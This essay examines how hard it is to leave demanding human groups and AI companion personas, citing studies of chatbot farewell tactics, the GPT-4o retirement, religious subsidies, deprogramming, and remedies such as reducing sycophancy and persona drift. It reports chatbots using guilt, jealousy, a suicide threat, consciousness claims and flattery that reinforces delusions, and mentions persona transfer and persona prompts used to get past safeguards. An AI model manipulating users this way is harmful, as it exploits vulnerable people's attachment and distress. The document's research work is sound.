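| It grabs the user by the arm | 63 | 1.6 |
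| It complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| It protests that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| It exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained the effect of the unfinished remark, and anger explained many of the extra messages sent in reply to the other remarks. People weren't staying because they enjoyed the conversation. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, and one offered to come back after eight that evening.

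These effects are large in relative terms, but the amount of time involved is small. Manipulation may not explain all of the difference, since a friendly goodbye closes a conversation while "one more thing" invites a question. In a later experiment, the same tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app altogether, so a company that uses them may prolong a conversation briefly but later lose the customer. The results are much better evidence that some apps try to delay users than that any app can keep them from leaving.

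### Pleas, jealousy and a threat

Ending a relationship of several months is more serious, but the evidence about it comes from very few people. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chat histories.

One woman's companion criticised her clothes and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to break up, it produced a message threatening suicide. She knew it wasn't a person, but it frightened her enough that she is afraid to try another AI relationship. Another participant's companion sent jealous notifications while she was visiting her boyfriend. A third woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. A fourth woman's quarrels with her AI boyfriend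 cost her money because he would "block" her, and winning him back used up her free messages for the day.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that these systems are designed to hold on to their users. The behaviour is real, but the transcripts can't show that anyone designed it. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book, and the model may just have been playing the part. Six of the 16 participants used a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek, rather than a companion app. Six participants, including the woman whose companion threatened suicide, had ended their relationships, so these pleas can fail.

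Guilt may matter more in long relationships than in short ones. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, guilt explained none of the extra time, as they had expected for people who had known a chatbot for only 15 minutes. But Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found guilt in Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, which the user knew was not real. Another had a panic attack after waking to find the site down. These are single posts picked from several thousand about heavy attachment, so they show that such reactions occur but not how often.

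### GPT-4o goes, returns and goes again

In the best-documented case, the users wanted to stay, but the company ended the arrangement. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, by Wu's (2026) calculation in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. By the summer of 2025, many people thought of it as a friend, partner or colleague. It was also behind most of the spiral personas that Lopez found.

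On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the old model from the model menu for most users. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested within hours on X and Reddit under the slogan "Keep4o", and one student told the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying users, which was the campaign's only success.

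The next dispute began in late September, when users noticed that ChatGPT was sending some of their conversations to a different model even though they had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI confirmed that it did this as a safety measure when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. By then, families had begun to sue the company over harm they blamed on its chatbot, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. These families were objecting in part to the same warmth that the campaigners wanted to save.

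On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that newer models had more adjustable personalities and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had several hundred million users, so that was still several hundred thousand people. Campaigners objected that the figure was artificially low because free users couldn't select the model and ChatGPT kept switching paying users back to GPT-5.

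This time OpenAI didn't give way. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes the campaign eight months on. On 28 February, just over thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with placards and several hundred paper cranes. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that others could run it, or at least to promise not to delete them. By 11 October, a petition to keep the model in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures, a separate one for releasing the weights had 472, and OpenAI had not answered.

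Some users kept using GPT-4o through the API, the paid service that lets other software use OpenAI's models. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), that access will end on 14 January 2027. Moving to a newer model was also a temporary solution. OpenAI had said that feedback about GPT-4o shaped GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

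### A friend who can't be moved

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% said it had become part of the writer's work. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (28% against 15%), but not clearly more likely to mention grief. The loss of choice and the grief seem to have been separate complaints, and only the grief counts as an exit cost here.

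Few people wrote about taking their companion elsewhere. Lai thinks this is because they considered the companion inseparable from the model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one user wrote. In Wu's larger collection of 57,419 intelligible posts, up to March 2026, only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% said nothing else was as good. But both studies collected only posts with the "keep4o" hashtag. Someone who moved happily to another chatbot in August would have had no reason to use it, so these figures are weak evidence of how many users could replace the model. The 381 accounts in Lai's sample were also a tiny fraction of GPT-4o's users.

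Other users have moved, or tried to. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, many of the 58 users Jaime Banks studied tried to recreate their companions on another service. In July 2026, at least two large platforms in China deleted the companions users had built, on the day new national rules took effect. The journalist 姜 (2026) interviewed more than ten affected users for *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"). Some exported over a million characters of conversation into programs on their own computers. One student couldn't, because another user had created her companion's character. Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant and had never told anyone about the relationship, didn't try, and spent her nights rereading the old messages until she fell asleep.

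It is hard to know exactly what these people lost. Users often said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that claim and, as its title indicates, rejects it. If the newer models are as empathetic, much of the loss must lie in a familiar manner and a shared past, which no rival can supply, however good it is.

### How bad the loss is

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the widest study of such losses. It documents 30 occasions from February 2023 to May 2026 on which a platform shut down, restricted or altered an AI companion. For 19 of these, it analyses about seven million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after, using three unrelated forums to allow for general shifts in mood. Anxiety, stress, grief and expressions of suicidal thoughts all rose at once. Several of these reactions were worse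 when the change took away something central to the relationship, and when the company gave users little help with the transition.

Users didn't choose when the change happened, so their earlier troubles can't easily explain a sudden jump. That makes this better evidence than a survey of people who chose when to leave. But the researchers included changes other than complete closures only if there was a documented negative reaction, which biases the average toward bad outcomes. They also measured forums rather than individual users, so if contented users stay away after an update and distressed ones post ten times a day, the forum's mood will fall further than its members' does.

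*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a comparison in which Replika users reacted with more sadness to the removal of erotic role-play in 2023 than ChatGPT users did to the arrival of GPT-5. When asked to imagine losing various things, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they used but less than a beloved pet. I would not rely much on people's guesses about future grief, but that ranking is believable.

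### A leaver with no congregation

| What a leaver can lose | In a strict human group | With one AI persona |
|---|---|---|
| Property and skills | A share in common wealth, or years of schooling that employers ignore | Usually little, apart from saved chats and working habits built around one model |
| Relationships | Most of her friends at once, and sometimes her family | One, perhaps the closest she has |
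| Identity and meaning | A faith and a place in it | Feeling understood, or chosen for a mission |
| Freedom from punishment | Shunning, or trouble for her children | Pleas and jealous messages, until she deletes the app |
| Company in leaving | Others stay, so she goes alone | Not an issue, unless she also belongs to a following |

A persona can't tell a user's mother to stop speaking to her or get the user's children expelled from school, so a user who leaves one clearly faces milder punishment than someone who leaves a community. But because the relationship is private, nobody knows that Cheng Yu has lost her companion, so nobody shuns or comforts her. A former Jehovah's Witness can at least explain to a stranger what has happened to her and expect to be believed.

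Leaving a dyad could be as hard as leaving a group in one respect, the loss of the relationship itself. A person who leaves a church may find new friends in a few years, though they will never have known her as a child. A new persona will know nothing about her, and Cheng Yu's choice suggests that for some people even a copy with all the old conversations wouldn't replace the original. The GPT-4o protests make it quite plausible that distress at parting would keep a minority of users, like Anna, with a persona that was no longer their best option.

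The campaigners' reactions don't show that anyone would accept a harmful demand to avoid losing a companion. They were fighting to keep something they liked, and the company wasn't asking them to give up their friends or their medicine in return. People who choose to leave would probably also suffer less than people whose companion is taken away, because someone who has come to dislike her companion has less to miss.

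### After the first two weeks

Almost nothing is known about how people fare after the first shock. Lai's posts cover nine days, and the data from Do and colleagues stop after 14. Wu's collection ends about six weeks after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. None of these datasets runs long enough to show whether users had found more human company by the following winter, moved on to a new persona, or were still grieving.

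Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and one for people who feel addicted to chatbots. Relapse, recovery and mutual support was one of the largest themes, at about 13% of posts. That figure can't be used to estimate how often people relapse after quitting, because the researchers didn't follow the posters over time, and anyone who quit easily has probably never visited such a forum.

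The human evidence doesn't make clear what a long follow-up would find. Luther's former Witnesses were still unhappy years later, while the Facebook users felt slightly better within a month. Someone who gives up a persona might resemble the former Witnesses if it had been her main company, or the Facebook users if it had been keeping her from other people.

When a model's retirement is announced in advance, researchers can study how losing it affects the people who rely on it. They could survey those people before the retirement, along with similar people whose model is staying, and contact both groups again after a month and after a year. They would need to ask about friends, sleep and mood, and whether the person had adopted another companion. GPT-4o's retirement from the API in January 2027 is one such opportunity, although the people still using it there must be among its most determined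 users.

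## What has loosened the hold of human groups

Most of the evidence on what weakens a demanding group's hold on its members comes from government policies with other aims. Franklin Roosevelt's administration wanted to feed the unemployed, and Israeli politicians wanted the votes of ultra-Orthodox parties. Economists later worked out how such policies had affected religious life. The evidence from deliberate efforts to free members is much weaker.

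### A clinic open to everyone

When Anna's group opened a clinic worth 10 to her, her membership became worth 80, while life outside was still worth 50. If the government opens an equally good clinic for everybody, members gain nothing, because they already have one. But life outside becomes worth 60, so the gap that keeps Anna loyal shrinks from 30 to 20. A grant worth 10 to members and nonmembers alike would leave the gap at 30. By this reasoning, a public service weakens a group's hold only if it replaces something the group provides.

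Small loans seem to have loosened the hold of religious groups in Indonesia. In 1997 and 1998 the rupiah fell from 2,400 to 16,000 to the dollar, and food prices rose to more than two and a half times their earlier level. Chen (2008), in *Club Goods and Group Identity*, used a survey of 8,140 households to find out whether the families that lost most became more religious. Comparing poor and rich families couldn't settle this, since devotion might itself affect income. Chen therefore used two accidents of the crisis. The price of rice rose faster than that of other crops, which protected families with rice fields. Government employees had salaries fixed by law, so they lost more than their neighbours.

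Households headed by a government employee were about 6 percentage points more likely than others to increase their communal Koran study, while families with more rice land tended to cut back. Neither pattern appeared among service workers or owners of dry fields, who were similar in many ways but whose jobs and crops exposed them differently to the crisis. Overall, each dollar of monthly non-food spending per person that a household lost made it about 2 percentage points more likely to increase its Koran study, and the average loss was $4.70. Hard-hit families didn't take up sport or join savings clubs, and they worked slightly longer hours, so they weren't just filling spare time.

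Chen thinks households that increased their Koran study were getting a kind of insurance. For example, study groups made announcements to help people find jobs. Among these households, the likelihood of needing alms or credit for basic needs fell by half within three months, compared with a fall of 5% among households that took no part. In villages with a bank or another lender, hardship had about 80% less effect on Koran study. Differences in the number of shops, or between town and country, didn't explain this. But lenders weren't placed in villages at random, so some other difference could still be responsible.

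Reading the Koran with one's neighbours isn't a harmful commitment. In other work, Chen linked it and other signs of religious intensity to communal violence during the crisis, but this link doesn't show that the lenders prevented any violence.

Outside credit could also weaken the help that a religious group's poorest members still rely on. During the crisis, household spending within a village diverged less where there were more places of worship, but it diverged more where credit was available. Chen's explanation is that religious groups moved money from luckier families to unluckier ones, whereas families that could borrow looked after themselves. The members who rely on this help may include many newcomers, since Chen adds in the 2010 published version of the paper that religious institutions did most to cushion people who had been less religious before the crisis.

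In the 1930s the United States replaced church charity on a far larger scale. Public aid rose more than sixfold between 1933 and 1939 under the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme against the Depression. *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out During the Great Depression* (Gruber and Hungerman, 2005) examined the charitable spending of six large Protestant denominations, state by state. Churches might have cut their charity only because their members were out of work. To rule this out, Gruber and Hungerman used changes in how long each state's representatives had served on the House committee that allocates federal money. These changes affected how much relief a state received but not how rich its churches were.

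Each dollar of New Deal relief reduced church charity by about three cents. The total reduction was tiny compared with New Deal spending, but it equaled 30% of what the churches had been spending on charity, enough to explain nearly all of the decline in those years. The figures count foreign missions as charity, and they don't show whether anyone left a church or felt freer to leave.

Governments can push people back toward these groups by withdrawing help. Gruber and Hungerman mention that after cuts to immigrants' welfare in the 1990s, one denomination spent 20 to 38 cents more for each dollar lost. The people it helped may have had few other sources of help. In a separate study of United Methodist churches, Hungerman found that a larger federal benefit displaced church charity almost entirely in relatively homogeneous communities. Strict groups are extremely homogeneous, so public services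 might displace much of their aid too, though a study of Methodists is weak evidence about the Hasidim.

### Paying a group to ask for more

A subsidy for members strengthens a group's hold, unlike a public clinic, because it makes belonging more attractive than life outside. Berman (2000) argues in *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice* that Israel's support for ultra-Orthodox men in full-time religious study led their community to demand more of them.

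In his account, years in a yeshiva, or religious seminary, show that a man is committed, because someone who cared more about money would have left to earn some. But Israel also let students put off military service and paid them stipends. A young man might be in a yeshiva to avoid the army, so he had to stay longer to convince his neighbours that he was committed. Israel's ultra-Orthodox men stayed until they were 40 on average. *Subsidized Sacrifice* (Berman, 1999), a companion paper on policy, reports that only 6% of men aged 25 or over in Montreal's Hasidic community studied full time. Even at 41 to 45, when they were exempt from the army for life, 46% of Israel's ultra-Orthodox men were still studying.

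The best test compares Sephardi and Ashkenazi ultra-Orthodox Jews. Sephardi Jews, whose families mostly came from Arab countries, formed their own ultra-Orthodox party in 1984 and soon won large subsidies for their schools and seminaries. Ashkenazi Jews, whose families came from Europe, already had such support.

| Change from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s | Sephardi | Ashkenazi |
|---|---|---|
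| Men aged 25 to 54 in full-time study | 38% to 53.9% | 46.8% to 54.4% |
| Children per woman | up 2.00 | up 0.71 |

Muslim, Christian and other Jewish women in Israel received the same child allowances but had fewer children over the same period, which makes it hard to attribute the increase to the allowances. As its party grew, the Sephardi community also gained new schools and leaders along with the money, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the money from theirs.

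The economist Yoram Weiss objected that by 40 a man has nothing left to prove to people who have known him all his life. Berman replied that older students say they are still untested because they have never left, and that fathers of that age will soon need the community's help to buy flats for their married children. Berman also estimated that a student of 35 could have earned more than twice his stipend, which counts against the simpler explanation that men with so little secular schooling can't find good work.

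After a later reform let ultra-Orthodox men in Israel avoid the army without studying, fewer of them studied and more worked. In 2014 Israel exempted ultra-Orthodox men aged 22 and over, and it later lowered the regular exemption age from 35 to 24. The Bank of Israel's *Lowering the Israeli military service exemption age for ultra-Orthodox men* describes research by Avraham Zupnik and Noam Zussman, who compared men who became exempt with men just too young to qualify. By 2015, the share of 23-year-olds in a yeshiva had fallen by about 6 percentage points relative to 21-year-olds, and the share in work had risen by 4. Among 26-year-olds, lowering the regular exemption age reduced the share studying by 8.6 points and raised the share working by 5.

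The effects are clear, but 6 points was only about 8% of the men studying, so the draft had been keeping only a minority of them in study. Berman had warned in 1999 that easier exemptions would make membership more attractive and that the community would probably add some other sacrifice to compensate. Zupnik and Zussman studied work, education and wages, so they couldn't have detected a new sacrifice such as a stricter dress code.

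Governments can also cut financial support, as Israel did in 2003 when it sharply reduced its allowances for large families. The Jerusalem Post reports that employment among ultra-Orthodox women has since risen from about 50% to 81%, and among men from 43% to 53%. The cuts probably explain only a small part of this. *The effect of child allowances on the labor supply* (Mazar, 2018) compared parents of many children with parents of few and attributed to the cuts increases of 3.6 percentage points among women and 2.3 among men. These estimates cover all large families, not just ultra-Orthodox ones.

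Cutting support can do damage. In the 1990s, families with a father in yeshiva earned only 18% of their income and already lived below the poverty line, so children would bear much of any cut. Berman proposed replacing the subsidies with job training and family benefits for anyone who needed them, whatever their religion. Such benefits give a group no reason to tighten its entry requirements, because outsiders receive them too. They can still discourage work, as Mazar's results suggest, but that problem is common in welfare policy.

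### Help for people who want to leave

Someone with no secular schooling may need a course and a flat before he can leave his community, while someone like Yisroel, who already has a trade, may need a lawyer and new friends. Footsteps in New York and Hillel in Israel offer this kind of help to people leaving ultra-Orthodox communities. It improves their prospects outside and replaces some of the company and practical support they lose, but it can't restore a lost relationship with their parents.

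Most research on exit programmes concerns violent extremists. Typically, a caseworker assesses the person's needs, arranges support such as housing, training, therapy or a mentor, and eventually closes the case. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2024) found 47 studies of such programmes from 2000 onwards, of uneven quality. None compared participants with similar non-participants well enough to show whether the programmes worked. The studies do offer useful advice on running a programme, such as matching clients with practitioners they can trust. The review also covered efforts against other kinds of violence, where mentoring had mixed results.

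Low relapse rates can be misleading without a comparison. EXIT-Deutschland, which has helped people leave German neo-Nazi groups since 2000, has reported that about 3% of its clients relapse. But people who ask for help in leaving have usually already decided to leave. If 95 of every 100 clients would have stayed out anyway, the programme has prevented about two relapses per 100 clients, whereas if 50 would have stayed out, it has prevented about 47.

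*Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (2018), by the psychologist David Webber and colleagues, is one of the few studies with a comparison group. It found that detained members of the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka who went through a full rehabilitation programme, including vocational training, counselling and the arts, became less extreme over a year than those who received very little of it. But the army had already destroyed the Tigers, so the detainees, unlike people whose congregation still meets nearby, had no group to return to.

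New friends probably matter a great deal. *Motivational dynamics of German Salafist jihadists* describes three men who all benefited from having non-radical people to rely on after prison, but it includes nobody who lacked such people. Researchers could learn more if an organisation with too many applicants for housing or mentors to help at once chose whom to help first by lottery, then compared them with the rest a year later.

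Poorly designed help can make matters worse. Maiberg (2026) warns in *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes?* that a programme based on untested assumptions may radicalise people further. Maiberg also reports that only about half of practitioners measure progress with standard tools or set criteria. Lewis and colleagues found 17 studies in which an excessive focus on risk hindered the work. Someone who came for help with housing is unlikely to confide in a caseworker who treats him mainly as a threat.

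A programme that succeeds in helping people leave a group could also make that group stricter. The easiest people to help are probably the least committed, and in Carvalho and Sacks's model a leader with few moderates left has less reason to keep the rules mild. That is no reason to refuse anyone help, but the members who stay may need watching over too.

### Forced deprogramming and its end

Deprogrammers tried to break a group's hold on its members by destroying their belief in its doctrine. Ted Patrick began the practice in the United States in 1971. Parents soon hired him and others to seize their adult children, confine them for days and argue with them until they gave up their new religion. Some parents first got court orders giving them legal control over the convert, but a California appeals court rejected this use of the orders in 1977.

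The sociologist David Bromley collected records of 397 deprogramming attempts on members of the Unification Church from 1973 to 1986. The member left in roughly two-thirds of them. That figure overstates the effect of deprogramming, because Eileen Barker found that many of the church's converts left within a few years anyway. Parents who hired a deprogrammer often got their child back a year or two sooner, but they risked permanently losing the child's trust if the attempt failed.

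Coercion may also have made leaving more painful. In a survey of 154 former members of several groups, Bromley and a colleague found that nightmares, confusion and similar symptoms were more common among people deprogrammers had held by force than among those who had left on their own. Families may have been more likely to hire a deprogrammer for a child who was already in trouble, so part of this difference could have existed beforehand. Still, the survey doesn't support the idea that force helps people recover.

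Lawsuits eventually made deprogramming financially ruinous in the United States. In 1991 three men abducted Jason Scott, an 18-year-old member of a Pentecostal church in Washington State, and held him for five days. He pretended to give in and then escaped. In 1995 a jury awarded him nearly $5 million from the deprogrammers and the Cult Awareness Network, an anti-cult organisation whose volunteer had referred his mother to the deprogrammers. The network went bankrupt the following year. In Japan, the family of Toru Goto, a Unification Church member, confined him for more than twelve years, until 2008. He never gave up his faith, and he too later won damages.

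Voluntary counselling replaced deprogramming. A counsellor, often a former member, talks with the person about the group's history and methods, and the person can walk out at any time. This avoids the worst harm of deprogramming, but it works only with people willing to listen, and there is little good evidence about its results. *Disengagement and reintegration as psychosocial capacity-building after violent extremism* (Ramaswamy, 2026) followed six people through therapy after they had left extremist or similar circles. They described changes in their trust in others and in how they understood themselves. All of them had been out for at least two years, so their accounts concern recovery and can't show whether counselling persuades anyone to leave.

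### Headscarves in French schools

A government can also ban a practice that the group demands. Whether the ban frees people depends on what the practice does for them. Carvalho argues that a headscarf can let a devout woman work among strangers without losing her reputation at home.

Suppose a job across the city is worth 30 to Amal, but she would lose 40 in reputation by working there with her hair uncovered. If she wears a headscarf, she keeps her reputation and loses only 5 to discomfort and hostile stares, so she wears one, takes the job and gains 25. If the employer bans headscarves, the job would leave her 10 worse off, so she stays at home. Her cousin values the job equally but would lose only 20 in reputation, so she keeps working without a scarf and gains 10 instead of 25. The ban makes both women worse off. But if a neighbour's father forces her to cover her hair, the ban gives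 her an excuse that he can't easily argue with. This was a serious argument for France's 2004 ban on conspicuous religious symbols in state schools.

Abdelgadir and Fouka (2020), in *Political Secularism and Muslim Integration in the West*, compared Muslim women young enough to have been at school under the law with slightly older ones, and checked whether the same change had occurred among non-Muslim women. Fewer of the younger Muslim women had finished secondary school. Economic Research Forum's *France's headscarf ban* (2019), a summary of their work, reports that the gap in attainment between Muslim and non-Muslim girls more than doubled, and that fewer of the affected women later joined the labour force. The women also perceived more discrimination. Both their religious and French identities grew stronger, so the ban may not have simply driven them away from the rest of society.

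*Effects of Banning the Veil in French Schools*, a paper by Éric Maurin and Nicolás Navarrete Hernandez in *Economic Policy*, reaches a more favourable conclusion. It mainly examines an earlier measure, a 1994 circular in which the education minister told head teachers to keep conspicuous religious signs out of schools. Muslim girls' results rose after the circular. Both findings could be right. Head teachers in 1994 had more room to negotiate with families, and a flexible rule may have helped girls like the neighbour without shutting out girls like Amal. Or the effect reported in one of the studies may have come from some other change in French schools, not from a ban.

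A ban on German-language teaching in some American states after the First World War seems to have backfired. In *Backlash* (2020), Fouka found that German Americans who had gone to school under the ban were more likely to marry one another and to give their children very German names, and less likely to volunteer in the Second World War.

Hostility to a whole group can even help its leaders keep members. In the ten-hour example, the group needed a rule that cut the value of Anna's outside hours from 5 to 2. If her neighbours and employers shun her for being a member, those hours lose value anyway, and the group keeps her commitment without the rule. Publicly calling a group a cult may put off people who are thinking of joining, but it could also leave existing members with fewer outside friends to turn to.

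### Which evidence is strongest

The evidence is strongest that offering the benefits elsewhere loosens a group's hold. Chen's study and Gruber and Hungerman's study covered different countries and decades, and both found ways to separate the effect of money from the effect of religion. They showed that when help is available from another source, people rely less on a religious group, or the group gives less. The evidence on subsidies is nearly as strong. The Sephardi comparison and the 2014 reform both suggest that men study longer when the state rewards them for it, though the evidence that the community deliberately raises its demands is less direct.

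Bans come third, because careful studies reach different conclusions about whether French girls gained or lost. Help for leavers comes fourth, because almost none of the many studies can show what would have happened without it. Confronting the belief comes last, because the records of deprogramming lack a proper comparison and there is hardly any evidence for voluntary counselling. Nobody should repeat deprogramming. The order reflects how much researchers know, not how much good each approach could do. For example, a flat and a place on a training course might well help a secret non-believer more than a small loan.

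Hardly any of these studies measured a harmful commitment. Chen counted families at Koran study, Gruber and Hungerman counted dollars, and the Israeli studies counted students, births and jobs. Participation is much easier to count than harm, but either can fall without the other. A father may stop going to services, for example, and still refuse to speak to a son the group has expelled.

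## What changes to AI systems and law could do

In the earlier example, Anna stayed with a demanding persona worth 30 to her, for a total of 60, because distress at parting would have cut the value of a rival from 65 to 55. A company or a government could free her from the persona's rule in three ways. Removing the rule would let her keep the persona and spend her hours outside, for a total of 80. Removing the distress would let her leave for the rival and get 65. Making the persona worse company, so that it was worth only 20, would also lead her to leave, since she would get 50 by staying and 55 by leaving. But she would then be 5 worse off than she was under the rule, so a measure that only takes away the benefit can free people and still hurt them.

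### Less flattery

AI researchers call flattery *sycophancy*, and Moore and colleagues found signs of it in more than 80% of the chatbot messages they examined. It comes largely from training, because companies adjust their models to produce answers that people rate highly, and people like to hear that they are right. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a California chatbot bill, cites a Stanford study in which AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. After one flattering conversation, people were less willing to repair a quarrel, surer that they had been right, and more trusting of the AI. Flattery is therefore part of the benefit, but it can also make users lose friends and so worsen their outside option.

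Training a chatbot to state only facts wouldn't solve this. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a conversation between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user. In the model, a flattering chatbot can draw him into a delusion even if everything it tells him is true and he knows it may be flattering him. In an invented example, a man gives his theory of physics even odds of being right. Ten facts bear on it, five for and five against, and each is strong enough to double or halve the odds. All ten together would leave him where he started, but if the chatbot mentions only three favourable facts and he takes them at face value, he ends up at eight to one in favour. He could ignore them if he were certain the chatbot had picked them to please him. If he thinks it may have picked them fairly, his confidence will still rise, though by less.

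By their own measures, developers have greatly reduced flattery in their models. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. In October it released an update made with help from more than 170 clinicians. The table shows the share of replies in deliberately difficult conversations that met OpenAI's own standards, as judged by automated grading.

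| Subject of the conversation | Earlier GPT-5 | October 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 50% | 97% |

Clinicians who compared the update with GPT-4o saw a smaller gain, with 39% to 52% fewer unsatisfactory replies, depending on the subject. They agreed with one another only about three-quarters of the time.

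Independent testers also saw an improvement, but an inconsistent one. Research assistants who graded conversations for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) noted one in which GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and told the user to "stay with me". In another, GPT-5 calmed the user's more delusional impulses and didn't claim to be conscious. But they also saw GPT-5 redirect a user and reinforce the delusion in the same sentence. These comments describe single conversations, so they don't show how often either model responds badly.

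Safeguards seem weakest in long conversations, which matter most in a dyad. Moore and colleagues found claims of sentience much more often in longer conversations. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in December 2025 that its newest models scored 70% to 85% lower than an earlier model for flattery and for encouraging delusions. But when it had the new models continue real conversations that had already gone wrong with older ones, they changed course appropriately in only 10% to 37% of cases, depending on the model. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures are more useful for judging what training can change than what users encounter today.

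### Keeping a model in character

A chatbot can turn into a mystic because a language model can produce many characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that a model first learns to continue all kinds of text, which means learning to imitate the people and fictional characters in it. Further training then picks out and refines one character, the helpful assistant that users normally meet. On this account, a spiral persona is another character the model could already produce.

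*The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Christina Lu and colleagues, measured drift from the usual assistant character in three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It identified a pattern of internal activity that indicates how close a model is to that character. Emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature tended to move it away. When the researchers pushed a model very far, it often adopted a mystical, theatrical style. Keeping the activity within its normal range roughly halved harmful replies to prompts that used a persona to get around the model's safeguards, with little loss of ability. Those prompts differ greatly from months of conversation with a spiral persona, so the method is promising but unproven for this purpose.

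Giving AI models a steadier character would mainly reduce the demands placed on users. A model that doesn't claim to need help can still keep a user company without giving him someone to rescue. It can also leave open whether it is conscious without asking anyone to save it. Training it to deny consciousness could make it claim too much, since nobody knows whether an AI can be conscious.

It is less clear how much of the benefit would remain. In the trials by De Freitas, Kirk and their colleagues, warmth brought immediate relief but no better emotional health after a month. Neither team separated the effects of kindness from those of flattery or claims to have feelings. A company that wants to keep the kindness and drop the other two would need a trial that tests each separately.

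### Reminders, limits and referrals

Legislators like break reminders because they are easy to write into law. A notice every three hours reaches only people who talk for at least three hours, and no published trial seems to have tested whether it changes what they do next.

Evidence from other products suggests that prompts do little for people who didn't ask for them. TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could override. In a test, average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024. Limits that people choose for themselves work better. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott and colleagues gave people an app for setting their own limits on social media, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over about twelve weeks.

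Compulsory caps are stricter but not obviously more effective. After China limited how long minors could play video games in 2019, David Zendle and colleagues (2023) looked at about seven billion hours of play and found no sign that heavy gaming had fallen. They couldn't separate minors from adults, so they could have missed a drop among minors.

A reminder could even do harm. In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that many users already know what they are talking to and confide in it for that reason. Reminding an isolated person that her confidant isn't real may make her feel more alone. They offer an argument rather than experimental evidence, but it fits the experience of the member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI who felt that everything was cheap whenever a glitch broke the immersion.

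Session limits directly reduce the benefit users get, but they reduce the demands made on them only by chance, since a persona can ask for someone's savings in ten minutes. Referral to a crisis line, by contrast, offers something outside the user's relationship with the persona. Nobody has shown how many users follow such a referral. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) will require operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many referrals they issued, but not how many people called.

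### Taking the history elsewhere

Users can now move much of the information a chatbot has about them to another chatbot. ChatGPT lets people download their conversations. With import tools from Anthropic and Google, users ask the old chatbot to list what it remembers and paste the answer into the new one. European data protection law gives people a right to a machine-readable copy of the data they have supplied to a company, though it is unclear whether this includes the AI's half of the conversation. China's new rules require platforms to give users full control over their personal data, according to Xinhua (2026). None of this helps users keep a character that someone else designed, as the Chinese student found when her companion disappeared.

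If Anna can move her history to a rival, the rival is worth more to her and she loses less by leaving. But if she also takes a description of the persona, including its demanding rule, the rival plays the same part and she gets the same 60 from a different company. Spiral dyads already moved personas this way, and one user in Moore and colleagues' study did so to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Transfer makes users less dependent on a supplier, but it can leave them just as dependent on the persona, and it can undo a safety improvement that the supplier has just made.

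Import tools could reduce this problem by carrying over facts about the user, such as her job and her friends' names, and leaving out the old persona's account of itself. A determined user could still paste that account in by hand. Whether this brought the old persona back would depend on how well the new model kept to its own character.

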